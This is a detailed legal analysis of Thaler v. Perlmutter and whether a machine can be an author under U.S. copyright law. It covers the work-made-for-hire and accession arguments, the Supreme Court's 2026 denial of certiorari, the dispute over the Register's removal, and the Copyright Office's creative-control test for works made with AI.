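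The reply does not fully answer the comparison. Abbott wrote that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, "without any rhyme or reason," he would be their author, and asked why he should lose that status by running an AI all day. Abbott had no decision on photographs that random, and *Sarony* left the question open even for ordinary ones. But *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, says that almost any photograph can qualify because of the photographer's choice of subject, angle, lighting and moment. Since courts require very little from photographers, the Office needs a reason if it requires much more from people who use AI.

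That objection concerns how much a person must contribute, but Thaler had told the Office that the machine was the author. In the passage from *Alfred Bell*, an accident gets copyright because a person adopts it, but Thaler had not asked for copyright on the ground that he had chosen or adopted the picture as his own work. A court could hold that only people can be authors and still protect every photograph in the four cases.

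### Whether courts may ask how a work was made

Abbott also argued that the Office was "policing" methods of creation, which he said the Supreme Court had forbidden in *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017). That case was about decorations on cheerleading uniforms. Copyright does not protect the useful features of an article such as a garment, but it can protect artwork on the article if the artwork could exist separately. The justices held that this test depends on how people perceive the article and the artwork, so evidence of the designer's "methods, purposes, and reasons" is irrelevant.

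Abbott acknowledged that the Court had been interpreting specific words about useful articles. But he reasoned that the test is meant to identify artwork that would qualify for copyright on its own, so the method used to make a picture should also be irrelevant if the picture was never on a uniform. He cited *Feist*, where the Court wrote that copyright rewards originality and not effort, and *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned judges against ruling on the worth of pictures. The Department of Justice replied that *Star Athletica* has nothing to do with whether "author" can include a machine.

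The government has the much stronger argument here. Copyright law often depends on how someone made a work. If two people submit the same poem, but one wrote it and the other copied it from a magazine, only the first is an author, even though the two submissions are identical. Whether a work is a joint work or a work made for hire also depends on how it came about. *Feist* and *Bleistein* would prevent the Office from refusing a picture because it was easy to make or because an official disliked it, but the Office rejected Thaler's application for neither reason.

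In the reply brief, Abbott went further, writing that *Sarony* also requires courts to decide copyrightability without considering how a work was made. Miller did nearly the reverse in that case, deciding it on a list of what Sarony had done in his studio. Because nobody examined a work's originality before it received copyright in 1884, he thought it all the more important that an owner who sued should prove "originality, of intellectual production, of thought, and conception."

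### The Register's question and the staff manual

The Department of Justice traced the Copyright Office's view of computers to the Register's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in June 1965, which the Office published in 1966. The *Annual Report of the Librarian of Congress* (1966) lists Abraham L. Kaminstein as Register at the time. The Office wrote that "difficult questions of authorship" were emerging as computers became more sophisticated. The "crucial question" appeared to be whether a work was basically one of human authorship, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine had conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship."

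Millett quoted Register Kaminstein as writing that this "appears to be" the crucial question. The government replaced those words with "is" and added that a work conceived and executed by a machine would be ineligible for copyright. Kaminstein probably thought so too, since he otherwise had little reason to call the question crucial. But in the passages that the two sides quoted, he tentatively raised a question about a new problem and did not rule on it.

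Abbott called the report the "musings of a former Register" and, more seriously, misquoted it. He inserted the words "must be," so that the elements of authorship "[must be] actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine," which would make machine authorship a requirement. He also complained that the Office had never defined the traditional elements, although the passage he quoted gives examples: literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement.

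The other document is the July 1973 version of the *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices*, in which the Office stated that nobody could claim copyright in material that did not "owe [its] origin to a human agent." This is much closer to a rule than the Register's question, although the words that Millett and the government quoted do not mention computers. The statement was also fairly new. It appears in part 2.8, which the contents list of the 1967 *Compendium* marks as still to be prepared.

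The 1967 preface also affects how much authority the sentence has. In it, the Office described the Compendium as a general guide for its own staff and "not a book of 'rules' to be followed," and expected to keep revising it. Millett nevertheless wrote that the Office had "formally adopted" the human-authorship requirement in 1973 by updating its "regulations." IP Mall's *Compendium I & II* points out that internal manuals, unlike regulations, do not have the force of law, and cites *Kugel v. United States*, a 1991 decision by Millett's own court, the D.C. Circuit.

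After the new Act took effect, the U.S. Copyright Office repeated the requirement more fully. In *Compendium II* (1984), it told staff that the word "authorship" implies a human origin, and that material produced solely by nature, plants or animals is not copyrightable. This supports the government's claim that the Office has been consistent, but it cannot show what Congress understood in 1976.

Abbott objected that the Office had never put its test through notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses. But if the human-authorship requirement comes from the Act, as Millett held, the Office was applying the statute and did not need a rule of its own. The objection is stronger against the detailed tests the Office has developed since 2023 for works that people make with AI.

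### Did Congress adopt the Office's view?

The government used these documents to argue that Congress had adopted the human-authorship requirement along with the word "author." It cited *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998) for the principle that when legislators reuse a word an agency has already interpreted, courts sometimes presume that they meant to keep the agency's interpretation.

The facts in *Bragdon* were much stronger. Congress had copied the definition of disability almost word for word from an earlier statute that federal agencies had interpreted in formal regulations. The new law also told courts not to apply a lower standard than those regulations did. In 1976 the Copyright Office had a tentative passage in an annual report and a sentence in a staff manual, and Congress gave no comparable instruction about either.

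Millett drew the same inference, citing *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), which applies it when a term's meaning was "well-settled." To show that this meaning was well-settled, she added evidence that the government left out of its brief. In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), partly to study new works made with the help of machines. Before the Act passed, the Library of Congress published summaries of the commission's meetings, and Millett found no suggestion in them that a computer could be an author. In its final report, the commission saw "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes authorship.

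CONTU's report helps show what experts believed at the time, but the commission published it in 1978, two years after the Act. Its reasoning also partly described the computers of the day. The commission compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. If Thaler was right that his machine was different, that reasoning does not apply to it, but the commission's conclusion is still good evidence of what people in the 1970s meant by "author."

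Abbott's best reply came from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the sculpture case that the government cited for its definition of an author. In *Reid*, the justices refused to read Congress's silence about the word "employee" in the 1976 Act as approval of a line of cases under the 1909 Act. They wrote that silence is ordinarily "just that—silence." Staff guidance seems a weaker basis than a line of court decisions for inferring Congress's approval. But the Court in *Reid* also relied on the Act's text and structure, which weighed against the older cases. The text and structure favor the government on the meaning of "author," so its argument depends less on Congress's silence.

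Millett had also suggested that Congress accepted the human-authorship requirement by not changing the law after 1976. She cited *White-Smith Music v. Apollo* (1908), in which the Supreme Court gave weight to Congress's inaction in holding that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the music. Congress changed the law on mechanical reproduction the next year, so its inaction had been poor evidence of its views. The government did not repeat this argument. Abbott pointed out that the Office had not published a refusal of an AI-generated work before Thaler's, so Congress had little to approve or reject for most of that time.

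Abbott's last objection relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He argued that judges should not bring deference back by presuming that Congress had silently agreed with the agency. But the government had not asked for deference, and Millett cited *Loper Bright* before interpreting the Act. *Loper Bright* also lets judges treat an agency's view as evidence, especially if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since.

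The Office's view meets both of those conditions. It is weaker as reasoning, because the sentence in the 1973 manual, as Millett and the government quoted it, does not explain why an author must be human. The view can somewhat reassure a judge who already reads the Act as Millett did, but it would do little to persuade one who found the text evenly balanced.

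## Can a company or the owner of a machine be the author instead?

In 2013 a federal appeals court held that Marvel, the comics publisher, was legally the author of drawings by Jack Kirby. Cases like this give Thaler his best argument against requiring authors to be human. In the petition, Abbott cited the Marvel decision and wrote that companies and other nonhuman "persons" had been authors "without controversy for over a century." They become authors through the rules on works made for hire, so the strength of the analogy depends on how those rules work.

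### How an employer becomes the author

Suppose a toy company employs an illustrator, who draws a bear as part of the job. The drawing is a work made for hire because an employee prepared it within the scope of employment, and nobody has to sign anything. Under section 201(b), the company "is considered the author" and owns all the rights. The two can agree in a signed document that the illustrator will own the rights instead, but the company is still the author for other purposes, such as working out when the copyright ends.

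A freelancer's client counts as the author only if both sides sign a document agreeing that the work is made for hire and the client ordered it for one of nine uses listed in the Act, among them translations, atlases and parts of films. Another is the "supplementary work," which, according to the Copyright Office circular *Works Made for Hire Under the 1976 Copyright Act*, includes pictures that illustrate another author's publication. A publisher that commissions a drawing of a heart for someone's biology book can therefore be the drawing's author. A family that commissions an oil portrait cannot be the portrait's author, even if the painter signs such an agreement, because a painting that stands alone is not on the list. The family can own the copyright only if the painter transfers it.

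If the freelancer draws the heart in 2026 and the book comes out in 2030, the fixed term of 95 years from publication runs through 2125. The alternative limit of 120 years from creation applies only when more than 25 years pass between creation and publication.

The Cornell Law Review note *The "Work for Hire" Definition in the Copyright Act of 1976* traces the doctrine to employers' claims over what their employees made, and Congress first extended it by statute to some commissioned works in 1976. The House report in the U.S. Code calls the result a "carefully balanced compromise." Screenwriters and film composers had wanted employers to get only the right to use a work in their regular business, with the employee keeping the rest. Congress refused, but the dispute shows that it was balancing the interests of employers and clients against those of people who wrote and drew for a living.

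### How much the word "considered" proves

The Department of Justice accepted that companies and governments can legally be authors, but argued, quoting Judge Millett, that "the word 'considered' in the work-made-for-hire provision does the critical work." On this reading, Congress knew that a company does not create the work itself, but told courts to treat it as the author anyway. A copyright that would otherwise belong to the human creator passes instantly to whoever hired that person.

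This describes the mechanism a little loosely. Section 201(a) gives a copyright initially to the author, and section 201(b) makes the employer the author of a work made for hire, so the illustrator who made the work never owns the copyright. The House report calls the employer the "initial owner," and the government wrote of "initial vesting" earlier in its brief.

The history of the provision also weakens the argument. Millett reasoned that if Congress had wanted the word "author" to cover nonhuman entities by itself, it would have written that those who hire creators "are" the author, not that they are "considered" the author. But the 1909 Act had wording close to that. Its definition of "author" included the employer in the case of a work made for hire, according to the Congressional Research Service (1990). When Congress changed the wording in 1976, the House committee wrote that it was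 adopting a basic principle of the existing law, so it does not seem to have thought that "considered" changed anything. The Act's definition of a United States work also refers to "authors" that are "legal entities", so the word "considered" cannot support as much as Millett and the government infer from it.

But Thaler's analogy fails even under the older wording. A legislature would not need to say that "author" includes employers unless readers might otherwise think it doesn't. Under both statutes, a company becomes an author by a special rule that applies only after somebody has made something for it. The definition of a work made for hire supports the government better than the verb does. Howell noted in a footnote that the definition's phrase "his or her employment" implies a human employee. For the hiring party, Congress instead wrote "the employer or other person," and "person" in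 federal statutes ordinarily includes companies.

The analogy also reverses the roles. In the Marvel case, a company hired a human being, Kirby, to make the drawings. Thaler says that he, a human being, was the employer and that a machine made the picture. The Marvel case shows that a company can be the hiring party, but it is no precedent for treating a machine as the party hired to make the work.

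Abbott's partial answer was that a company registering a work made for hire does not have to disclose any involvement by a natural person, and that the Act covers works "lacking any direct or identifiable contribution" by one. A company can register a logo without naming the designer, but a person still designed it. Abbott cited no decision in which a company was the author of something that no person had made, and the cases he relied on involved an artist, a composer and a sculptor.

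Crouch accurately described the extent of the exception when he wrote that the Act permits a nonhuman "person" to be "considered the author" of a work made for hire. The government's main claim, that only a human being can be the "author" of a copyrightable work, is too broad if taken literally, because the toy company is legally the author of the bear. Millett avoided this problem by writing that a human being must have authored the work "in the first instance."

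### The Creativity Machine as an employee

Thaler also used work made for hire more directly, to claim the picture for himself. Abbott argued that the Creativity Machine had acted as an employee "solely for purposes of the 'work for hire' doctrine," which would make Thaler, as its employer, the legal author. (The application form had named the machine as author while also claiming a work made for hire. On Abbott's theory it should have named Thaler.)

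To show that this would not turn machines into employees under other laws, he cited *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), a dispute over the screenplay of *Friday the 13th*. The Second Circuit held that "employee" can mean one thing in copyright law and another in labor law. But the case was about whether a human screenwriter was an employee, and the court decided that he was not.

Abbott then turned to *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, where the Supreme Court listed the factors that make someone an employee under the Copyright Act. He wrote that Thaler had "total control" over the AI, more than *Reid* requires. But in *Reid*, the justices held that a sculptor was an independent contractor even though the organization that commissioned the sculpture had directed enough of the work to get what it wanted. The sculptor had used his own tools in his own studio for less than two months,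 and the organization had paid no payroll taxes or benefits. Most of these factors make no sense for software. Abbott also cited a page of Howell's opinion as evidence that Thaler had directed the machine, but on that page she rejected that assertion because it contradicted the record.

The Department of Justice answered that a nonhuman creator can neither enter into an employment relationship nor sign a written agreement. This is slightly too broad, since a publishing company can sign an agreement to prepare a work for a client. But a company can do so because it is a legal person, and its staff then write the work. The Creativity Machine has no legal personality and no staff. Congress wrote that an employer is considered the author. Abbott accused the Copyright Office of importing a requirement that is not in the statute, but his own theory also depends on a rule Congress did not write,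 that a tool is considered an employee.

Even a signed agreement would not have made Thaler's image a work made for hire. He applied to register a single piece of two-dimensional artwork, which, like the family's portrait, is not one of the kinds of commissioned work the statute lists.

| | Employee's drawing of a bear | Commissioned drawing of a heart | Creativity Machine's image |
|---|---|---|---|
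| Who made it | An illustrator on the staff | A freelancer | A machine, by Thaler's account |
| Why it is made for hire | Drawing it was part of the job | Both sides signed, and the use is on the list | It isn't: there was no employment, signed agreement or listed use |
| Author in law | The toy company | The publisher | Nobody |
| Length of copyright | 95 or 120 years | 95 or 120 years | None |

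Millett rejected the theory for a more basic reason. The Act protects only "original works of authorship," including when a work is made for hire, so a human being must have created the work before the question of who counts as its author arises. This reasoning depends on her earlier conclusion that an "author" must be human. Thaler would also have needed to show that a machine can be an employee, but that conclusion made the employment question irrelevant.

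### A cow, her calf and the copyright

Thaler's alternative theory was accession, an old doctrine of property law that does not require an employee. Under accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. Abbott traced the rule to Roman times and gave other examples, including new land that a river deposits along its bank. His most useful example was interest, which belongs to the owner of the principal and, like copyright, is not a physical object. Abbott argued that if the Creativity Machine had painted on canvas, Thaler would own the painting, and that Thaler should own the copyright for the same reason.

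The Department of Justice was willing to assume that Thaler might own the physical copies because he owned the machine. But it pointed out that section 202 separates owning a copyright from owning any physical object that holds the work. The family with the portrait can hang or sell the canvas, but the painter decides who may print the image on postcards. Congress had therefore ruled out Abbott's inference that whoever owns the painting also owns the copyright.

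Section 202 refers to the object that holds the work, such as a canvas, and not to the machine that made the picture, so it does not settle the whole question. Abbott could reply that Thaler's claim came from owning the machine. But section 201(a) still gives a new copyright to the author, and the government wrote that the answer depends on whether Thaler was the picture's author. Howell's objection that nobody can own a copyright that never arose also remains. Unlike a calf, which exists even if its ownership is unsettled, a copyright exists only if a work meets the conditions Congress set.

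One of Abbott's examples supports the other side. He quoted a sixth-century Irish king who is said to have ruled that "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy," which gave a copy to the owner of the original book. Congress has in effect rejected that rule in section 202, under which buying a book gives the buyer no copyright in its contents.

Thaler built, owned and used his machine himself, but most people who generate pictures today use a company's system running on somebody else's computers. Under accession, copyright would follow ownership of the machine, so these users would get none unless a contract said otherwise. That would be hard to reconcile with Abbott's argument that copyright in AI output is needed to encourage people to use these tools.

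The government added that the lower courts had found that Thaler failed to preserve the ownership argument, but the pages it cited do not quite support this. Howell's footnote concerned new facts about Thaler's role, and Millett's ruling concerned his claim to be the author because he had made and used the machine. Ownership was the one ground Thaler had given the Office from the start, as the government had noted a few pages earlier. Millett did not mention accession, so the appeals court made no ruling on it.

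### Thaler's own claim to be the author

No court decided whether building and using the Creativity Machine made Thaler the author. Howell found that he had waived that argument by telling the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously. According to Millett, Thaler's opening brief on appeal contained about ten pages on the argument and one sentence on the waiver. An appeals court generally leaves a finding in place if the losing side gives no reasons against it, so Millett did not address the argument.

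In the reply brief, Abbott argued that Thaler had conceded only that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship," and that the phrase "without any creative contribution from a human actor" was the Office's, not Thaler's. The Office did write that phrase, and "traditional" does leave room for some less direct contribution. But Thaler's letters to the Office did not identify that contribution, beyond calling him the system's user and programmer. Abbott had also repeated the Office's phrase without objection in the petition four months earlier.

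He also wrote that Thaler had "consistently" claimed authorship through his indirect contributions to building and using the system. This contradicts the passage he cited from Millett's opinion, where she wrote that Thaler first claimed in the district court to have instructed and directed the AI.

It is hard to tell whether Thaler's claim to be the author himself would have succeeded if he had made it in time. Millett wrote that the author of a work made with AI could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence," which seems to help Thaler, who had done all three. But she was explaining what the human-authorship requirement allows, and did not say what such a person must do to qualify. Using the system is probably a stronger ground for authorship than building it, since the inventor of a camera is not the author of every photograph people take with it. But a court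 would have needed to know what Thaler did to shape this picture, and the Office's file does not show that. The waiver binds only Thaler, and only in this case. Someone who claims authorship from the first application, and describes what they did, can still ask a court to decide.

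## Why the government asked the Court not to hear the case, and what the refusal settled

The Department of Justice needed the justices to leave the appeals court's ruling in place, not to agree that only people can be authors. That was an easier request, because the Supreme Court declines to hear nearly all the cases brought to it.

### How the justices choose cases

The Court receives several thousand petitions for certiorari a year and hears argument in about 60 cases. Four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. Under the Court's Rule 10, the main reasons to take one are that lower courts disagree with each other or that one of them has decided an important question of federal law that the Supreme Court should settle. The justices rarely take a case only to correct a lower court's mistake.

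A brief in opposition therefore usually makes two arguments. The winning side defends the ruling, because a justice who thinks it badly wrong may want to take the case. It also tries to persuade any justice who doubts the ruling that this case is a bad "vehicle", which is what lawyers call a case poorly suited to deciding a question. If a tenant's lawyer forgot to raise the main point at trial, for example, the tenant's case is a bad vehicle for deciding that point, however important it is. Under Rule 15, a winning side that doesn't mention such a problem in its brief in opposition may lose the chance to raise it later.

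At first the government filed no brief at all. It waived its right to respond, as winning parties often do when they think a petition has little chance. The Court then asked for a response. One justice can prompt such a request, and the Court does not normally grant a petition without one, so at least one justice probably thought the petition deserved an answer. Sauer (2025) asked for an extra month because the lawyers on the case were busy with earlier ones. These dates are from SCOTUSblog's docket for Thaler's case:

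| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | Abbott files Thaler's petition |
| 28 October | The government waives its response |
| 31 October | A group of academics files a brief supporting Thaler |
| 12 November | Two conservative groups file another |
| 26 November | The Court requests a response from the government |
| 23 January 2026 | The government files its brief in opposition |
| 9 February | Abbott files the reply |
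| 27 February | The petition is on the list for the justices' private conference |
| 2 March | The Court denies the petition without comment |

### Two versions of the question

A petition begins with the question the losing side wants answered, and the justices ordinarily consider only that question and whatever it fairly includes. The winning side may word the question differently in its own brief, and in *Thaler* the two versions had little in common.

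| | Thaler's question | The government's question |
|---|---|---|
| What the Court would decide | Whether a kind of work can have copyright | Whether the appeals court "correctly upheld" a refusal to register |
| What the question covers | "works outputted by an AI system" | "an image" |
| What people contributed | No "direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" | "no human author had been identified" |

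Thaler's version of the question covers a large class of works, because someone may contribute to a work without making a "direct" or "traditional" contribution. The class might include pictures by someone who spent a week typing prompts into an image generator, and it might include Thaler's own picture, since he built the system that produced it. Abbott explained in the reply that the wording came from the Copyright Office's own test of who produced the "traditional elements of authorship." An answer from the justices could have helped or hurt everyone who makes pictures this way.

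The government's version of the question covers one picture and one application. The word "identified" matters most because it makes the issue what Thaler told the Office, not how his machine works. The wording also replaces a question about what the law is with one about whether three judges decided a particular case correctly, which the justices usually decline to review. It even narrows the government's own claim, because to answer yes, the Court would have needed to decide only that a machine cannot be an author, not that every author must be human.

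The government's version fits the application better. Thaler later named himself as the author, but the courts held that he did so too late.

Abbott also described the issue inconsistently in the petition, at one point as whether anyone can own a work "generated using AI," and at another as whether an AI's owner, user or developer owns what it creates. An illustrator who uses AI to finish a drawing has arguably generated a work using AI, and the government did not dispute that the illustrator can have copyright in the part they drew. If the Court had taken the case, it would have had to work out which question it had agreed to answer.

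### No disagreement among the courts

The Department of Justice argued that Millett's ruling did not conflict with any decision of the Supreme Court or another appeals court. It therefore discussed the photograph cases and *Star Athletica*, which Abbott had presented as inconsistent with the ruling. The department added that Thaler had not found any appeals court that had reached the result he wanted.

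Abbott conceded most of this. He wrote that there "cannot be a circuit split now," because Thaler had received the first published refusal to register a work on account of AI and had filed the first lawsuit to challenge one. He pointed instead to a conflict with other countries, including Britain and China. That conflict is a reason for Congress to look at the law but a weak reason for the Court to take a case, since another country's copyright statute can differ from the American one even if American judges have read theirs correctly.

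Abbott's better argument, made in the petition, was that if the Court refused this case and overturned the Office's test in a later one, "it will be too late" for the industries concerned. Copyright disputes are slow, and more than seven years passed between Thaler's 2018 application and the Supreme Court's refusal. But the justices usually wait so that several appeals courts, working on different facts, can show them where a rule causes trouble. In early 2026 they had only one appellate opinion, and it concerned a very unusual application.

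### The narrow case that Thaler had made

Abbott had argued that the refusal would discourage investment in creative AI. The government answered that this "vastly overstates the significance of this case," because Thaler's own statements to the Copyright Office left machine authorship as the only question in the case.

Abbott thought the same facts made the case an "ideal vehicle." The record was short, he wrote, and the two sides disputed no facts. Because Thaler maintained in his application that he had not carried out the traditional elements of authorship himself, the justices could decide the legal question without first working out how much he and the machine had each done.

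Both descriptions are fair. The simple record would have made it easy to decide whether a machine can be an author, but it would have been almost no help with other questions. A judge deciding how much prompting is enough to make a person the author needs to see the prompts, the rejected versions and the changes the person made by hand, and Thaler's record contains none of these.

The reply then weakened the claim that the facts were clean, which depended on Thaler having contributed nothing creative himself. Abbott now disputed that Thaler had disclaimed all human contribution, and he asked the justices to consider Thaler's "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions." Before doing so, they would have had to decide whether the appeals court was wrong about the waiver. Such an obstacle makes a case a bad vehicle, although Abbott wrote in the same document that there were no procedural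 hurdles.

Abbott did find a gap in the government's account of AI-assisted works. The government had pointed to the hundreds of such works that the Office has registered. Abbott replied that the Office makes applicants disclaim the AI-generated parts, a requirement that the government's brief does not mention. He was right that registering a work that contains AI-generated material is different from protecting that material. If a novelist illustrates a book with pictures that the Office regards as AI-generated, the novelist can register the text, but the registration does not cover the pictures.

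To show how strict the Office is, Abbott cited two works whose makers had written hundreds of prompts, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the prize-winning picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Office had refused to protect the AI-generated images in both. The dispute over such works is serious, but these examples support the government's argument against review, because the people who made them claimed to be their authors and described what they had done. A case brought by one of them would have been much more useful than Thaler's for deciding whether the Office was treating such people fairly.

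Abbott argued that the case was important because most commercial works submitted for registration would soon rely at least partly on generative AI. This argument has the same difficulty, because a work that relies partly on AI usually has a human contributor too, and Millett had written that such works can still be copyrighted.

### Three outside briefs

Three amicus briefs (filings by people who are not parties to the case) urged the Court to hear it, but they sought quite different outcomes.

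Professors Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig, with a group of other academics and lawyers, supported Thaler and asked the Court to hold that AI-generated works can have copyright. They proposed treating the AI like an employee, with its user or owner as the legal author. They also suggested that Thaler was himself the author because he had designed and trained the system, or that an AI could be the author if it did most of the creative work. The group did not settle on one of these three theories of who the picture's author was. Much of their brief was about economic growth and international competition, which bear more on what Congress should enact than on what it meant by "author" in 1976.

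The brief from Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the related Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund is also formally on Thaler's side, but Thaler might have lost if the Court had followed it. Schlafly (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles*, objected that the D.C. Circuit had relied on the statute and avoided the Constitution. If only the statute requires a human author, lobbyists can ask Congress to change it, and human writers cannot be sure they won't have to compete with copyrighted machine-made works. Schlafly wrote that there were strong arguments on both sides of the constitutional question, but he described the groups' interest as defending incentives for human authorship. He suggested that a ruling with the right outcome and the wrong reasons should be "affirmed on different grounds."

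The constitutional question was in some ways clearer than Thaler's, but the appeals court had not decided it, and the Supreme Court generally prefers to review an issue after a lower court has ruled on it. Schlafly suggested sending the case back so that the lower court could consider the Constitution first. He also warned that other appeals courts would inevitably use different reasoning from Millett's. If he is right, the appeals courts will come to disagree, and the justices had little reason to act before then.

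Law professor Lea Bishop supported neither side in *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae* (2026). She rejected machine authorship in one sentence, saying that only legal persons can hold property. She wanted the Court to protect people who write prompts, arguing that even a prompt as simple as "image of a leather tome" supplies the small creative spark that *Feist* requires. She also wanted the Copyright Office to return to its old "rule of doubt," under which it registered a work if a court might reasonably find it copyrightable, and left the hard questions to judges.

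Bishop preferred Thaler's case to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a pending suit about a picture that took more than 600 prompts, because so many prompts make it hard to tell creativity from mere effort. That worry is sensible, but Thaler's record contains no prompt at all, so the justices could hardly have ruled on whether a short prompt is enough. Bishop correctly wrote that Thaler had "consistently asserted ownership as the man behind the machine," but Thaler told the Office that the machine was the author of the work he claimed to own.

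The Court probably never considered her brief. According to the docket, the Court did not accept it for filing in January. It appears there again as "submitted" on 8 March, six days after the denial.

### The dispute over the Register's job

By the time Thaler's petition reached the Supreme Court, President Trump was trying to remove Perlmutter as Register of Copyrights. Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May 2025, and later named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as acting Librarian. According to SCOTUSblog, the dispute over Perlmutter's job began on 10 May, a day after her Office released a report on AI. She sued, mainly arguing that only a properly appointed Librarian could fire her and that Blanche was not one, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025). The appeals court that had ruled against Thaler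 let her stay in office while her case continued. On 27 October the administration asked the Supreme Court to pause that order, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Blanche v. Perlmutter*.

Three days later, Thaler's lawyer, Abbott (2025), in *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, asked the justices to put the petition aside until they had decided the case about Perlmutter's removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*, which was about the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that Perlmutter's removal appeared to be connected with her views on AI and copyright, that the administration and members of Congress had criticized her policies, and that the rules might soon change. He also thought the other cases might clarify who the proper respondent was.

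The request is hard to reconcile with Abbott's statement in the petition, three weeks earlier, that the creative and AI industries "cannot wait." In the request, Abbott also mentioned a conflict between Perlmutter's policies and recent rulings on fair use, which is a separate issue from authorship.

The government answered in the second footnote of its brief that the Review Board had made its final decision on Thaler's application years before either of the other cases arose, so their outcome would have "no bearing" on whether that decision was right. This is a good answer because a change of Register in 2026 could not alter a decision made in 2022 or the record behind it. A new Register could perhaps be more generous to people who use AI as a tool, but Millett had held that the Act itself requires a human author, and a Register cannot waive a statutory requirement.

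On 26 November, the justices asked for a response to Thaler's petition. The same day, they deferred the administration's request about Perlmutter until they had ruled on *Slaughter* and on a similar dispute over Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. They denied Thaler's petition on 2 March without waiting for either ruling.

Those rulings came at the end of June 2026. In *Slaughter*, the Court held that presidents can fire members of independent agencies without restriction, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. But in an unsigned, two-sentence order on 30 June, it refused to let the administration remove Perlmutter while her lawsuit continues. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) points out that the order left open whether Trump can remove officials at the Library, which formally works for the legislative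 branch. The justices wrote that their denial was "not a ruling on the merits," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

Perlmutter therefore kept her job, although she had not won her case. In early July the trial judge asked both sides for further briefs (Reid, 2026, *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*). By early October the administration was again urging the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her during the appeal, this time arguing that the decision protecting Cook did not help her (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

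### What the denial means

The justices gave no such explanation when they turned Thaler down, but that denial was not a ruling on the merits either. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950) that a refusal to hear a case implies nothing about the Court's view of it. Fewer than four justices voted to take Thaler's case, and nobody outside the Court knows why. They may have agreed with Millett, wanted to wait until lower courts disagreed, or disliked the record in this case. Some may have thought Millett was wrong and still preferred a later case.

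The Supreme Court decided only not to hear the appeal, though some press reports wrongly presented the denial as a ruling that AI-generated art cannot have copyright. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands. It requires a human author but does not rule out copyright for works that people make with AI.

The result is final for Thaler in this case, and the Office's refusal to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" stands. Millett's opinion also binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the D.C. Circuit, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it.

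Judges outside the D.C. Circuit may follow Judge Millett's opinion or reject it. Suppose a company in Chicago applies to register a picture, names its AI system as the author, and gets the same refusal as Thaler. The refusal would allow the company to sue someone who copies the picture. The trial judge would have to decide whether the picture has copyright, and the Seventh Circuit could review that decision without being bound by Millett's opinion. The Seventh Circuit would probably agree with her, given what it wrote about authorship in *Kelley*, but a different answer from any appeals court would create the conflict between circuits that Thaler's petition lacked.

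The Copyright Office applies the human-authorship requirement to applications from the whole country. An applicant in Texas who names a machine as the author can expect the same refusal as one in Washington, and will have to go to court to get a different answer. Schlafly described the ruling as enforceable in the District of Columbia, with the 50 states left in uncertainty. That is roughly right about precedent, but it understates the practical effect.

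## How much a person must contribute to a work made with AI

Most people who make a book or a picture with AI want to be named as its author, a claim Thaler gave up, so it matters to them how much they must contribute. According to the Department of Justice's brief, the Copyright Office decides each case by "the extent to which the human had creative control over the work's expression." The government described this test to show that the Office accepts many works made with AI, but did not ask the justices to approve it.

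### The creative-control test

The test comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance*, a policy statement that took effect on 16 March 2023. The Office treats AI as a creative tool, like a camera or a guitar pedal, and asks what the person did with it. If a machine produced the "traditional elements of authorship" and the user did not have "ultimate creative control," the Office will not register the result. For example, when a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system chooses the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

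The guidance contains two slightly different standards. "Extent" suggests a matter of degree, while "ultimate" control suggests having the final say. Someone who writes half the lines of a poem and has a chatbot write the rest has a lot of control over the poem, but not over every line. In practice, the Office avoids this problem by applying the test to the parts of a work, so it would register the lines the person wrote and leave out the others.

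The Office asked for public comments in August 2023, after it had published the guidance. It received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. The resulting report, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), came out on 29 January. In it, the Office kept the test, explained how it applies to several kinds of contribution, and concluded that Congress did not need to change the law. The Office also promised more registration guidance and an updated staff manual. A year later, government lawyers defending the Office in court still relied on the 2023 guidance, the 2025 report and the 2021 edition of the manual.

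In the report, the Office first discussed uses of AI that only assist an author, such as removing a crowd from a scene, making an actor look younger or suggesting an outline for a book. These uses do not affect copyright. One example involved the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded "Where That Came From," and an AI model developed from Travis's old vocal tracks changed the voice to Travis's while keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing. The Office registered the recording in 2024 because the people who made it had used AI as a tool and not to generate expression.

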